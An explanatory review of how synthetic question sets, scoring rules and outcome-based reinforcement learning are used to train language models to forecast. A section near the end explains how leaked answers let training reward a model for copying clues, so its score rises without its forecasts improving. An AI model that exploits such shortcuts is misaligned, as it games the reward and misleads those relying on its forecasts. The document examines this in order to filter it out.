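# Training Language Models to Forecast Open-Ended Questions with Synthesised Data

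## Forecasting questions, scores and the shortage of training data

Judgmental forecasting means predicting discrete events, such as who will win an election, whether two governments will sign a treaty, or which company will name a new chief executive. Both the questions and the answers are in ordinary language. Statistical forecasting, by contrast, extends a series of past measurements, such as rainfall or inflation. People practise judgmental forecasting in tournaments and on sites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, where they put probabilities on future events, sometimes with money at stake. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and others found that forecasting skill varies widely, that training improves it, and that some "superforecasters" consistently beat their peers.

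A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, can answer the same questions. Much of the early work tested ready-made models. Training a model to forecast is harder, mainly because it requires thousands of questions with known answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write such questions from old newspaper articles. They produced OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions, and used it to train OpenForecaster-8B, a model with eight billion adjustable parameters. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 under the title *Curating the Future*.

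*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. At time t, the forecaster has an information set I_t, which contains only what was available before t. A question specifies an event Z, a rule for deciding whether it has happened, and a resolution date τ, later than t, when the answer becomes known. The forecast is P(Z = 1 | I_t), the probability of the event given that information.

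### Binary and open-ended questions

Chandak and colleagues' system used a Guardian live blog from 17 July 2025 to produce the question "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine", with that day as the deadline. The question came with a line of background and rules for resolving it. The answer had to be a full name, and the Ukrainian parliament's own announcement would settle it. The correct answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

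This is an open-ended question. The forecaster has to produce a name and give the probability that it is right. A binary question on the same event would be "Will Yulia Svyrydenko become prime minister by 17 July?", and the forecaster would only have to give a probability. Whoever wrote the binary version has already done part of the forecasting by thinking of her. A multiple-choice question reveals almost as much about the answer.

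Chandak and colleagues argue that the events most worth predicting are often ones nobody has listed. Their example is the question of which company the US government would buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. Open-ended answers are harder to mark, however, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A simple string comparison would treat "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as different answers, so a second language model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

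### Why a model's ignorance is useful

A language model's weights (its parameters) stay fixed once training ends, and its training text contains nothing from after a date called its knowledge cutoff. Researchers can therefore ask it to forecast events that happened after the cutoff, compare its forecasts with the known outcomes at once, and use the comparison to train or test it. Testing a forecaster on past events while withholding whatever appeared after a chosen date is called backtesting. Asking about real future events and waiting for the outcomes is far too slow for a training process that needs thousands of corrections.

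All of this depends on knowing a model's training cutoff, and published cutoff dates are imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Still, the only firm bound is a model's release date, because nobody can train a model on text written after its release.

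Chandak and colleagues used the model's release date to separate training events from test events. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model released in April 2025. It has no official cutoff, and when asked for one it most often gives October 2023 or June 2024. They trained it on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August, which it could not have read about before its release. It may already have read about some of the training events, and questions about those would give it practice at remembering rather than forecasting. Chandak and colleagues consider this acceptable because the model usually treats questions about 2024 as questions about the future.

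### Scoring a probability

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the standard score, which was designed to avoid tempting forecasters to misstate their beliefs. For a binary question, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of yes and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and they are usually averaged over many questions. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

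For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the multi-class Brier score adds up the squared errors over every outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%. If the favourite wins, the score is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If the second candidate wins, it is 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86. This is Brier's original form, and on a yes/no question it counts the same error twice, once for yes and once for no. His own example had ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern binary scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the binary scale.

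The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log score penalises confident wrong forecasts more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of −4.6. If the forecaster says 100% and is wrong, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is minus infinity.

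The log score's severity causes trouble when some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Paleka and colleagues work out a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of outcomes is flipped at random. If 5% are flipped, a forecaster who knows every true probability does best on the log score by never going below about 9% or above about 91%. This matters for training on machine-made questions, because some of them will have wrong answers.

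Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines S(P, Q) as the expected score from reporting P when the truth is Q, with higher scores being better. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only the honest report, P = Q, reaches the maximum. On the Brier score, lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

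Using the plain distance between p and y instead of the squared error rewards exaggeration. The honest report of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 100% has one of 0.30. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, is no better for judging probabilities, because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. Training on an improper score would push a model towards reporting probabilities it has no grounds for.

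### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 equal bins as the usual choice.

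A small example from Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, has nine guesses about whether a picture shows a cat, a dog or a toad, sorted into five bins:

- Two guesses fall between 40% and 60%. Their average confidence is 54.5%, and one is right, a gap of 0.045.
- Four fall between 60% and 80%, with an average of 68.75%. Three are right, a gap of 0.0625.
- Three fall above 80%, with an average of 86.7%. Two are right, a gap of 0.2.

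The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.104. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine guesses have an ECE of about 0.18 if the guess of exactly 70% goes into the lower bin, or 0.24 if it goes into the upper one. Nine guesses are far too few for a real evaluation, but the choice of bins also affects the ECE, to a lesser degree, on a test set of a few hundred questions spread over 15 bins.

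A worse problem is that good calibration requires no insight. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask, for each one, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five is elected. The event happened 20% of the time in the 10% group and never in the other, so the ECE is about 0.01. The second forecaster scores worse despite knowing more, because ECE does not measure discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

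The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to pull them apart. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the forecaster uses K distinct probabilities. The value P_k occurs n_k times out of N, and on o_k of those occasions the event happens. The base rate, the overall share of events that happen, is ō. Then:

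Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n_k / N) (o_k / n_k − P_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) (o_k / n_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)

Reliability is calibration error, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. This sense of "resolution" is unrelated to the resolution of a question. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

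For the conclave, uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The forecaster who says 1% throughout has zero reliability error and zero resolution, and so scores 0.0099. The one who singles out front-runners has a reliability error of 0.0005 and a resolution of 0.0019, for a total of 0.0085, which is rightly the better score. Siegert notes that the three terms add up exactly only when the forecasts within each group are identical, so sorting continuous probabilities into bins leaves a remainder.

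The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score means little without its question set. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news reports affect model forecasts, used market questions of which only 15% resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 15% to every question would score 0.1275. On a set where half the questions resolve yes, the best constant forecast scores 0.25, so scoring 0.1275 would take considerable skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of forecasts.

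Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower Brier score is better. Chandak and colleagues reverse the sign of the binary score, so higher is better. They also use "Brier score" for their own free-form version, which scores a single free-text answer and the probability given to it.

| Score | Used by | Range | Better | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Brier | Brier | 0 to 2 | lower | 0.5 for a constant 50% on yes/no |
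| Binary Brier | Paleka and colleagues | 0 to 1 | lower | 0.25 for a constant 50% |
| Binary Brier, sign reversed | Chandak and colleagues | −1 to 0 | higher | −0.25 for a constant 50% |
| Free-form Brier | Chandak and colleagues | −1 to 1 | higher | 0 for any answer given 0% |
| Log score | Paleka and colleagues | −∞ to 0 | higher | −0.69 for a constant 50% |

### Learning from outcomes

A score can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning from outcomes, the model writes several responses to the same question, each with its own reasoning, answer and probability. A program scores each response against what happened, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the wording of the better responses more likely and that of the worse ones less likely. Chandak and colleagues use a variant called GRPO, which compares eight responses at a time. This method doesn't require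 people to write examples of good forecasting for the model to imitate, and such examples are scarce. But the reward depends only on the end of the response, so sloppy reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as careful reasoning that does. Telling the two apart takes a large number of questions.

### Why resolved questions are scarce

Forecasting sites are the obvious source of questions, but few of their questions survive strict selection. Manifold users resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, by Paleka and colleagues' count. Some were personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?", and in every month more than half had attracted fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often discard questions with few forecasters to remove the personal ones, but this also removes sensible questions that resolved before many people had noticed them.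 *The Corroboration Illusion* pooled the question sets from July 2024 to August 2025 of ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of forecasting. It kept only resolved yes/no questions that came from four forecasting sites and that news could plausibly help answer, which left 734.

Many questions also take months or years to resolve. Chandak and colleagues had to go back five years to find 20,000 resolved Manifold questions with a reasonable volume of trading. Much of that period lies before the training cutoff of any recent model, so the model may have memorised the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that the usable period after the cutoff is getting shorter, because developers now train on text from closer to the release date and replace their models sooner. A short period leaves few questions, most of them about the next few weeks.

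Existing questions also skew towards what people like to bet on. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in one count of ForecastBench, 468 were about sport. Metaculus leans towards science and technology, Manifold towards its users' own lives, and US politics is common on all three. ForecastBench adds questions built from databases, but these follow a handful of templates. Half of its 6,402 questions in that count came from a single database of armed conflicts, and asked whether a type of violence in a given country would exceed its recent average. A model trained on this mixture might learn mainly to forecast sport and conflict statistics.

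Most prediction market questions are binary. Chandak and colleagues object that a model has a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly without understanding it, and that training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. The problem may be worse when a question set resolves unevenly. If only 15% of the answers are yes, a model that always says no is right 85% of the time. A proper scoring rule reduces the problem because it heavily penalises confident wrong guesses, but it cannot remove the luck from any single question. On an open-ended question, faulty reasoning rarely leads to a specific correct answer such as "Yulia Svyrydenko". The argument is persuasive but hard to test in isolation. Chandak and colleagues trained one model on binary questions and another on open-ended ones, but the binary questions came from Manifold and the open-ended ones from Forbes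 articles, so topic and source changed along with the format.

### From hand-written questions to generated ones

Earlier datasets had already moved partly away from betting sites. For *ForecastQA* (2020; conference version 2021), Jin, Khanna and colleagues had crowd workers write and check 10,392 multiple-choice questions about events in the news, and models could read only articles from before the event. Autocast, from Andy Zou and colleagues in 2022, went back to questions from forecasting sites and supplied news articles to read alongside them. In 2024, Hui Dai and colleagues automated the writing with Daily Oracle, for which a language model turned each day's news into yes/no and multiple-choice questions. This produced plenty of questions, but Paleka and colleagues judged that most were so specific that nobody would have asked them before the event. Other researchers had built open-ended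 sets for testing models, and Chandak and colleagues added a way to produce enough open-ended questions for training. *FutureSim*, a 2026 test environment that replays news to forecasting programs, has since adopted the same approach and cites the narrow range of market questions as one reason.

The chain from newspaper to trained forecaster runs as follows:

1. Researchers collect dated news articles, about 248,000 of them for OpenForesight.
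2. A language model writes questions whose answers are in the article.
3. Another model throws out the bad questions and rewrites those that give away the answer.
4. A search program finds older articles on the subject, from well before the resolution date, for the forecasting model to read.
5. The forecasting model writes several responses, each with an answer and a probability.
6. A judging model decides which answers match the true one, and a formula turns each verdict and probability into a score.
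7. The training procedure makes the better-scoring responses more likely.
8. The researchers test the result on questions about later events, from newspapers that played no part in the training.

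## Turning news into questions with known answers

A news article usually gives an event, its outcome and a date, so a language model can turn it into a question without anyone having to wait for the answer or look it up.

### From article to candidate question

The articles behind OpenForesight come from CCNews, a news archive that the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes in monthly snapshots. The choice of newspapers was limited, since Reuters, the Associated Press and many other large outlets now block Common Crawl because AI companies train on its archives. After removing duplicates, Chandak and colleagues had 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. The subjects range from geopolitics and crime to sport and the arts, but more than three quarters of the articles come from two outlets, the American business magazine Forbes (44%) and the Indian daily Hindustan Times (32%).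 The rest come from the Irish Times (12%), Deutsche Welle (9%) and CNN (3%).

DeepSeek-v3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads each article and writes three candidate questions. Each candidate has five parts, shown here for the question about Ukraine's prime minister:

| Part | Content for the Ukraine question |
|---|---|
| Question | Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025? |
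| Background | Parliament is due to vote on the appointment. |
| Resolution criteria | The parliament's official announcement settles the question. It resolves on 17 July 2025, the day of the vote. The answer must be a full name, as the announcement gives it. |
| Answer | Yulia Svyrydenko (answer type: name) |
| Source | The Guardian's live blog of 17 July 2025 |

The instructions tell the writing model to ask about the most consequential fact in the article. The answer must be one to three words long, appear word for word in the article, be the only correct one, and not be a number. The question must be in the future tense, include a deadline, and make sense to a ten-year-old who has not seen the article. The background must give a start date at least a few days before the article's publication and must not mention anything that happened after that date.

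These rules are in tension. The model has to take the answer from the article while writing as if the article did not exist yet, and the background has to explain the situation without revealing the outcome. The background of the Ukraine question does this well, mentioning the coming vote, which forecasters would need to know about, without naming any of the candidates.

The resolution date is either the date the writing model proposes or the article's publication date, whichever is earlier. For the Ukraine question, both are 17 July. The rule is meant for articles that report an event late, and it works only if the model detects the delay. Chandak and colleagues checked dates more thoroughly for their test questions but decided that doing so for the training questions would cost too much.

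The Ukraine question cannot be in the training set, which ends in April 2025. Its source and date match the validation set, 207 separate questions that the researchers used to compare training choices. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write these questions from 500 Guardian articles published in July 2025.

### Checking, choosing and rewriting

A different model, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, then checks each candidate question separately against the article. The question must not be in the past tense, the article must settle the answer beyond dispute, the answer must be short, definite and not a number, and no other answer could also be right. A question that fails any of these tests is discarded. The Ukraine question should pass easily, since parliament can confirm only one prime minister and the live blog reports who that was.

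About 60% of the candidates fail. The most common reason is that the article does not clearly establish the answer DeepSeek-v3 gave. Suppose an article says that a company plans to hold its next conference in Berlin. This does not settle a question about where the conference will take place, because the company could still move it.

By this point roughly 40% of the articles have no valid question left, 21% have one and 39% have several. When an article has several, Llama-4-Maverick keeps the one whose outcome matters to the most people. Limiting each article to one question makes the set more varied. Llama-4-Maverick picks the first candidate 44% of the time and the third only 27%. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the first question DeepSeek-v3 writes tends to be its best. Llama-4-Maverick may also tend to pick whichever question is listed first, and shuffling the candidates would have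 distinguished between the two explanations.

The next step is to remove answer leakage, which is wording that gives the answer away. Despite all the instructions, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. Llama-4-Maverick replaces any giveaway in the background and the resolution criteria with something generic or invented. If the criteria for the Ukraine question had included the phrase "a full name, such as Yulia Svyrydenko", the model would have had to substitute a made-up name. This fixes about 90% of the cases. The researchers find the rest with a plain text search and discard them. Only 6,760 questions are removed, so most of the leaking questions stay in the set in repaired form. The repair matters because, according to *Curating the Future*, training directly on the uncurated questions makes a model worse at forecasting.

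The last two steps remove questions with numeric answers and questions that resolved before 2024.

| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-v3 | 744,963 | |
| Valid according to Llama-4-Maverick | 295,274 | 40% |
| Best question per article | 157,260 | 53% |
| Leaks rewritten or removed | 150,500 | 96% |
| Numeric answers removed | 62,279 | 41% |
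| Resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 84% |

The step that removes questions with numeric answers discards 59% of the questions that reach it, almost the same rate as the main validity check. This is puzzling because the published instructions forbid numeric answers both when DeepSeek-v3 writes the questions and when Llama-4-Maverick checks them. Either both models failed to follow the rule tens of thousands of times, or this step also removed other kinds of answer.

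### What the finished set contains

Most of the answers are names, with people accounting for about 45% and locations for another 20%. Countries and titles follow with just under 4% each, then sports teams with 2%, and colours, organisations, currencies, brands and months with between 1% and 1.5% each. These shares are approximate because the published counts for the ten most common types alone add up to 57,516 questions, more than the 52,183 in the final OpenForesight dataset. The counts presumably describe an earlier version.

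This mix gives a model plenty of practice at thinking of candidates and choosing one. For example, questions in the set ask in which month a Marvel film will come out, or which US state will be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. The model gets much less practice at judging how large something will be, or whether it will happen at all.

To check the recorded answers, Chandak and colleagues gave the questions and their source articles to Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model they trained. Its answers matched the recorded ones for 95% of the questions. Some of the remaining 2,600 or so may be sound questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong.

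This tests reading comprehension, so a good result shows that the articles support the recorded answers, not that the questions were hard to answer beforehand. One sample question, in the researchers' shortened wording, is who will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana Transfer Scheme. Any competent model would answer Botswana with or without the article, so the 95% includes questions that are useless for forecasting.

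Making the training set cost $2,200, or about four cents per finished question. The test set cost $800 for 302 questions, or about $2.65 each. o4-mini-high, which wrote the test questions, costs roughly ten times as much to run as DeepSeek-v3. A second model, xAI's grok-4.1-fast, searched the web to confirm that each question's answer could be found and to find out when it first became known. People then reviewed the questions that remained from the original 1,000.

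The more expensive model, o4-mini-high, generated the validation questions and produced a usable one from 41% of the articles. DeepSeek-v3 did so from about 25% of its articles, before the cut by date. This difference hardly matters for a training set, because articles are plentiful and a cheap model can be run on more of them.

A fixed set of questions loses its value over time because newer models have already been trained on text about the events in it. Researchers can rerun the recipe on recent news, as *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, did to provide a comparison for its own method. It used a newer version of DeepSeek to write three candidate questions per article and kept Llama-4-Maverick for the checks. This produced 52,183 questions, the same number as in OpenForesight, with resolution dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The articles again came from the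 Hindustan Times and the Irish Times, this time alongside the Economic Times, Fox News and Mint.

### Writing the question first and finding the answer later

OpenForesight's leaks arise because the model that writes the questions is given the answers. This setup also limits the questions to events that a newspaper later reported. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by separating question writing from answering.

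The researchers start with a collection of English-language news and choose a cutoff date. They set aside everything published after that date and exclude any article whose date is missing or unclear. A model then uses only the earlier news to write a yes/no question about something that should be settled after the cutoff. A second model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, called the resolver, reads later news and archives and decides whether the event happened. The researchers discard the question if the resolver can't settle it with high confidence. Otherwise, they use the date of the earliest source that supports the outcome as the resolution date.

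For example, the method might use all the news up to 10 July 2025 to produce the question "Will Ukraine's parliament confirm a new prime minister by 31 July?" The model writing the question would never see the article reporting Svyrydenko's appointment, so it could not leak the answer from it. The resolver would later find the article and record the answer as yes.

The method can also produce questions about things that never happen. Lightning Rod, the company where the researchers work, gives the example of whether any corporate takeover will have broken the $181 billion record set by Vodafone and Mannesmann by 1 June 2025. If none has, newspapers are unlikely to report it, and a method that starts from reported outcomes would probably never produce the question. Forecasters need such questions because much of forecasting is recognising that a much-discussed event won't happen.

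Turtel and colleagues made 5,620 questions, mainly about politics, economics and companies. They trained a model on the 5,120 with forecast dates from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and kept the 500 with forecast dates from 1 February 2025 onward for testing. The time between forecast and outcome ranges from a few days to several weeks. Training improved the model's performance on both the test questions and a set from Metaculus.

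Even when the input to the model that writes the questions is restricted, its own training text may run past the cutoff date and include how the event turned out, which could shape the question. Turtel and colleagues also state that all the training events fall after the knowledge cutoff of Qwen3-32B, the model they trained. That claim deserves some caution because the Qwen3 models have no official cutoff and were released in April 2025, after every training forecast date.

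The resolver can also make mistakes. Turtel and colleagues treat these as noise and point out that the resolver has no access to the trained model's forecasts, so its mistakes cannot favour that model. Treating them as noise seems too optimistic if the mistakes are biased towards one answer. For example, a resolver that treats a lack of news as proof that nothing happened would record too many noes, and the trained model would learn to underestimate the probability of yes.

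### Asking about the real future

Writing a question before the event is the surest way to keep hindsight out of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues did this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), for questions meant to test forecasters. They generated the questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, asked about events up to the end of December, and determined the answers in the second half of January 2026.

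The process began with 2,000 recent news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies, which supplied subjects for the questions. Without these texts, the models produced vague, repetitive topics. For each text, a research agent (a language model that can search the web and read pages as it reasons) generated up to seven rough questions. Web access proved essential. In earlier experiments, models without it generated a question about whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025, when the launch had already moved to 2026, and made up sources for settling the questions.

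This gave 14,073 rough questions, and another agent turned each one into a precise question. For "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?", the agent would have to define what counts as a meeting. Where a term is too hard to define, the instructions suggest a measurable stand-in, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours in place of "war". The agent also has to name a source that will certainly exist on the resolution date and choose thresholds that leave the outcome uncertain, ideally with a probability between 30% and 70%.

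Other agents then judged the questions, each of which needed the top rating for quality, lack of ambiguity and whether an agent would be able to resolve it. Fewer than 11% remained after this check and the removal of duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions. A typical one asks whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve a particular eye drug by 31 December 2025. The most common subjects are regulation, US government policy, financial markets and international security, so the set is quite different from OpenForesight, which has many names of people and places.

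Bosse and colleagues ran three research agents to resolve each question, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A fourth agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. The agents resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled the remaining five as impossible to settle.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found that three should have been annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of all the questions are verifiable and unambiguous (95% interval: 91.6% to 98.9%). On the same sample, the automatic resolver got two outcomes wrong and missed two annulments, for an estimated accuracy of about 95% (interval: roughly 90% to 98%).

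Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of about 4% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. Their sample of 100 questions is too small to establish this, since their interval for the annulment rate extends to 8.4%. Questions that can be resolved may also still be poor. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted only 75%, judging 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

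The models' scores are better evidence that the questions reward skill. Gemini 3 Pro achieved a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. A forecaster who predicted the base rate of 29% for every question would score about 0.21. The models would be unlikely to rank in such a sensible order if the questions were trivial or badly resolved.

The resolver's agents do well when several websites report an outcome, but badly when the answer sits in a database behind a search form or when they have to establish that something obscure did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list in the last months of 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated the lack of reports on Google as proof that the names had not been added. On a question about road safety grants, Gemini 3 Pro looked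 at the current version of a government page and accepted its "last updated" date. Claude Opus 4.5 either looked up archived copies from the right period or recognised that it could not verify the answer, depending on the prompt.

These one-sided errors could affect *Future-as-Label*, where a single older Gemini model resolves every question. Discarding low-confidence cases will remove some of the errors, but not those the model makes with high confidence.

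FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, has since released a similar set of 1,417 yes/no questions covering October to December 2025, of which 27% resolved yes. Each comes with a research summary of about 12,000 characters that an agent compiled before the outcome was known. A new model can therefore forecast the outcomes from the same evidence without searching the web.

### How the three designs compare

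| | OpenForesight | Future-as-Label | Bosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Open-ended, with a short answer | Yes/no | Yes/no |
| What the writing model reads | The article containing the answer | News from before the cutoff date | The live web, before the event |
| Source of the answer | The same article | Gemini-2.5-Flash, reading later news | Three or four web agents |
| Wait for the outcome | None | None | Up to about three months |
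| Finished questions | 52,183 | 5,620 | 1,499 |
| Main expense | $2,200 in all, about four cents each | Writing each question, then researching its outcome | Dozens of agent runs per finished question |

In OpenForesight, about 95% is the share of questions that a model could answer from the source article. Bosse and colleagues also report about 95%, but theirs is the estimated share of questions on which the automatic resolver agreed with a careful human, so the two figures are not comparable. The human check is more demanding because it would also catch an outcome that a news report got wrong.

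The type of question depends partly on whether the answer is available when the question is written. An article about Svyrydenko's appointment shows that "who" has a single, short, definite answer. A question written a week earlier might not have one, because parliament might postpone the vote or appoint someone temporarily. A yes/no question with a deadline nearly always has an answer, so it is the safer choice when the outcome is still unknown. Turtel and colleagues argue that their method would extend to free-text answers, and nothing in the design rules it out, but the resolver would then have to find the right name as well as confirm or reject a given one.

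OpenForesight's advantage for training is that it produces tens of thousands of questions for a few thousand dollars, as soon as the news is out. Filtering can repair many of the faults that come from writing questions when the answer is already known. For testing, a few hundred questions may be enough, and it is worth paying more to be sure that none of them contains a hint. Chandak and colleagues spent more than 60 times as much per test question as per training question.

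In the design of Bosse and colleagues, the delay before questions resolve is easier to get around than the amount of computation. A team that wrote new questions every week would have some resolving every week after the first few months. But if every precise question went through all four judging agents once, the 1,499 finished questions took about 73,000 agent runs, before any work on the answers. At that rate, a set the size of OpenForesight, which has 52,183 questions, would take about 2.5 million runs. Having people settle the answers would not be practical either. People took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance, so a set that size would take them more than 11,000 hours.

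## Flaws in generated questions and how they are filtered

When a model writes questions from an article that already reports the outcome, clues to that outcome end up in the questions. Some questions contain the answer, and others are about details that nobody would have thought of before the event. A model trained on these questions can learn to exploit both kinds of clue, which raises its score without improving its forecasts.

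### Answer leakage

Suppose an article from 12 March 2025 reports that the Port Ellery Symphony, an invented orchestra, has appointed Marta Osei as its chief conductor. A leaking question and its repaired version might look like this:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who will become chief conductor of the Port Ellery Symphony by 12 March 2025? | Unchanged |
| Background | The post has been vacant since September. Osei first conducted the orchestra in January. | The post has been vacant since September. |
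| Resolution criteria | The orchestra's press release on Marta Osei's appointment settles the question. The answer must be a full name, such as "Marta Osei". | The orchestra's press release on the appointment settles the question. The answer must be a full name, such as "Jane Doe". |

A text search for the exact answer would find "Marta Osei" in the criteria, but it would miss the surname on its own in the background and a remark that the orchestra was about to appoint its first female conductor. Only the model that rewrites the questions can catch clues like these.

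Chandak and colleagues counted only verbatim leaks when they found them in over 40% of OpenForesight's selected questions, and some subtler clues seem to have survived the repairs. One sample question they published from the finished set asks which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025. The background, at least in their shortened wording, mentions that South Africa, the correct answer, holds the G20 presidency.

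### How training comes to reward a shortcut

The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a copied name scores as high as a well-reasoned one. Suppose the model writes eight responses to the leaking question about the conductor. Two copy the name from the criteria and give it a probability of 95%. The other six weigh up the candidates mentioned in older articles, choose someone else and give that person a probability of 30%. On the free-form Brier score, the copied answers get almost 1 and the others get −0.09, for an average of 0.18. GRPO compares each response with this average, so training makes the model more likely to copy and less likely to weigh up candidates.

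Training on a single question changes the language model very little, but in an unfiltered set copying works on a large share of the questions, while knowing about orchestras helps with only a few. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of GRPO in which several ways of answering earn the full reward. In this model, the way that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If copying is already more common than sound reasoning, training should therefore favour copying even on questions where both would have worked.

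If a model learns to pick a name from the question and give it 95% confidence, it may pick an irrelevant name when the question doesn't give away the answer. This hurts its Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers most.

### The filtering experiment

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with identical settings, changing only the questions:

- With 30,000 questions as DeepSeek-v3 had written them, the model became worse at forecasting than it was before training.
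- With 30,000 questions from which the leaks had gone, it improved.
- With 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, it reached higher accuracy and a higher free-form Brier score than in the second run, with a third of the data and a third of the training steps.

In 2025 they suggested that shortcuts might explain the first result, and *Curating the Future* states this as fact. The explanation is plausible. The unfiltered questions had other faults, including many wrong or doubtful answers, but faults of that kind usually slow learning rather than reverse it.

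The third result is harder to interpret. All 10,000 questions came from Forbes, so the source changed along with the filtering. It is also unclear which filters had been applied to the second set. According to one description, it went through only the leakage step. According to another, the questions were taken after that step, which in the pipeline follows the validity check and the choice of the best question. If the second description is right, the extra gain can't come from the validity check, because both sets had passed it. The researchers also made such comparisons on the validation set of 207 questions, where the untrained model gets about 19% right. On a set that small, chance alone can easily shift accuracy by two or three percentage points. The experiment is good evidence for removing leaks, but weaker evidence for the other filters.

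Training on clean questions can still teach a model to look for clues. One validation question asks who will give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitor programme by 23 July 2025. The answer is Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. The question does not name him, but its background says that the Secretary of State issues such directives. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with about 95% confidence, because the articles it had been given described an earlier demand of hers. After 800 training steps, it answered Rubio with 70% confidence, and its reasoning cited the background. Chandak and colleagues present this as an example of the model going from wrong to right. The trained model did read the question better, but the clue it used was written by someone who knew the outcome.

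### Questions that only hindsight would produce

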